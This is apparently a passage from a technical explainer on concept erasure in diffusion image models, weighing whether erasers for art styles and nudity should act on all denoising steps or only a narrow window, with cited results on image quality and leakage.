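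Erasing the painter's name only in the early steps should leave the church and sky arranged much as they would be without the name. On average, half of a style's push comes after about step 9 of 30, so the name can still add swirling strokes and strong colours. Zhou and colleagues' results on FLUX suggest otherwise, because their eraser may have weakened Van Gogh's style while acting only in the first fifth of the run.

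Lu and colleagues report recognition rates only for objects, so the late result for style comes from their example pictures. The eraser in that result skips only a tenth of the run. An eraser that acts only in the last third should leave more of the style, but it might still alter the strokes, since late corrections made a style harder to recognise in Meng and colleagues' test.

### When a narrow window is the better bargain

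Running an eraser at every step covers the early and late steps that a partial schedule misses, but suppressing a concept late lowers image quality and removes little of the concept. In the nudity test, suppression during the last ten steps lowered the CLIP score about 80 times as much per prompt blocked as suppression during the first five.

Stopping the eraser at step 20 of 30 should therefore recover nearly half of the lost CLIP score and let nudity through on two or three more prompts in every hundred. This assumes the windows' effects are additive, as they nearly were in the test. Weakening the eraser late in the run, as TASN does, is a more cautious way to make the same trade-off.

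The damage to other concepts depends on the eraser as well as the number of steps at which it acts. All seven erasers in Lu and colleagues' study normally act at every step, yet recognition of other objects ranged from 52% to 75%. Choosing a less damaging eraser may preserve more of the model than using a more damaging one at fewer steps.

A narrow window makes most sense for removing an incidental object that the prompt doesn't ask for, because the prompt won't bring it back. It also suits edits in which preserving the composition matters more than removing every trace, such as replacing one face with a similar one. A service that checks finished images can tolerate the concept returning in some of them, since it can discard those.

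A public service that erases nudity should do so at every noise level where the concept can still form, because prompts may be adversarial and edits may begin partway through the run. Meng and colleagues' method and *GRACE* check for the concept first, which spares most harmless images and so removes much of the reason for limiting erasure to a narrow window of steps. Developers can't rely on such checks in a released model, so the erasure must still work when someone else's sampler has already made the first ten steps.
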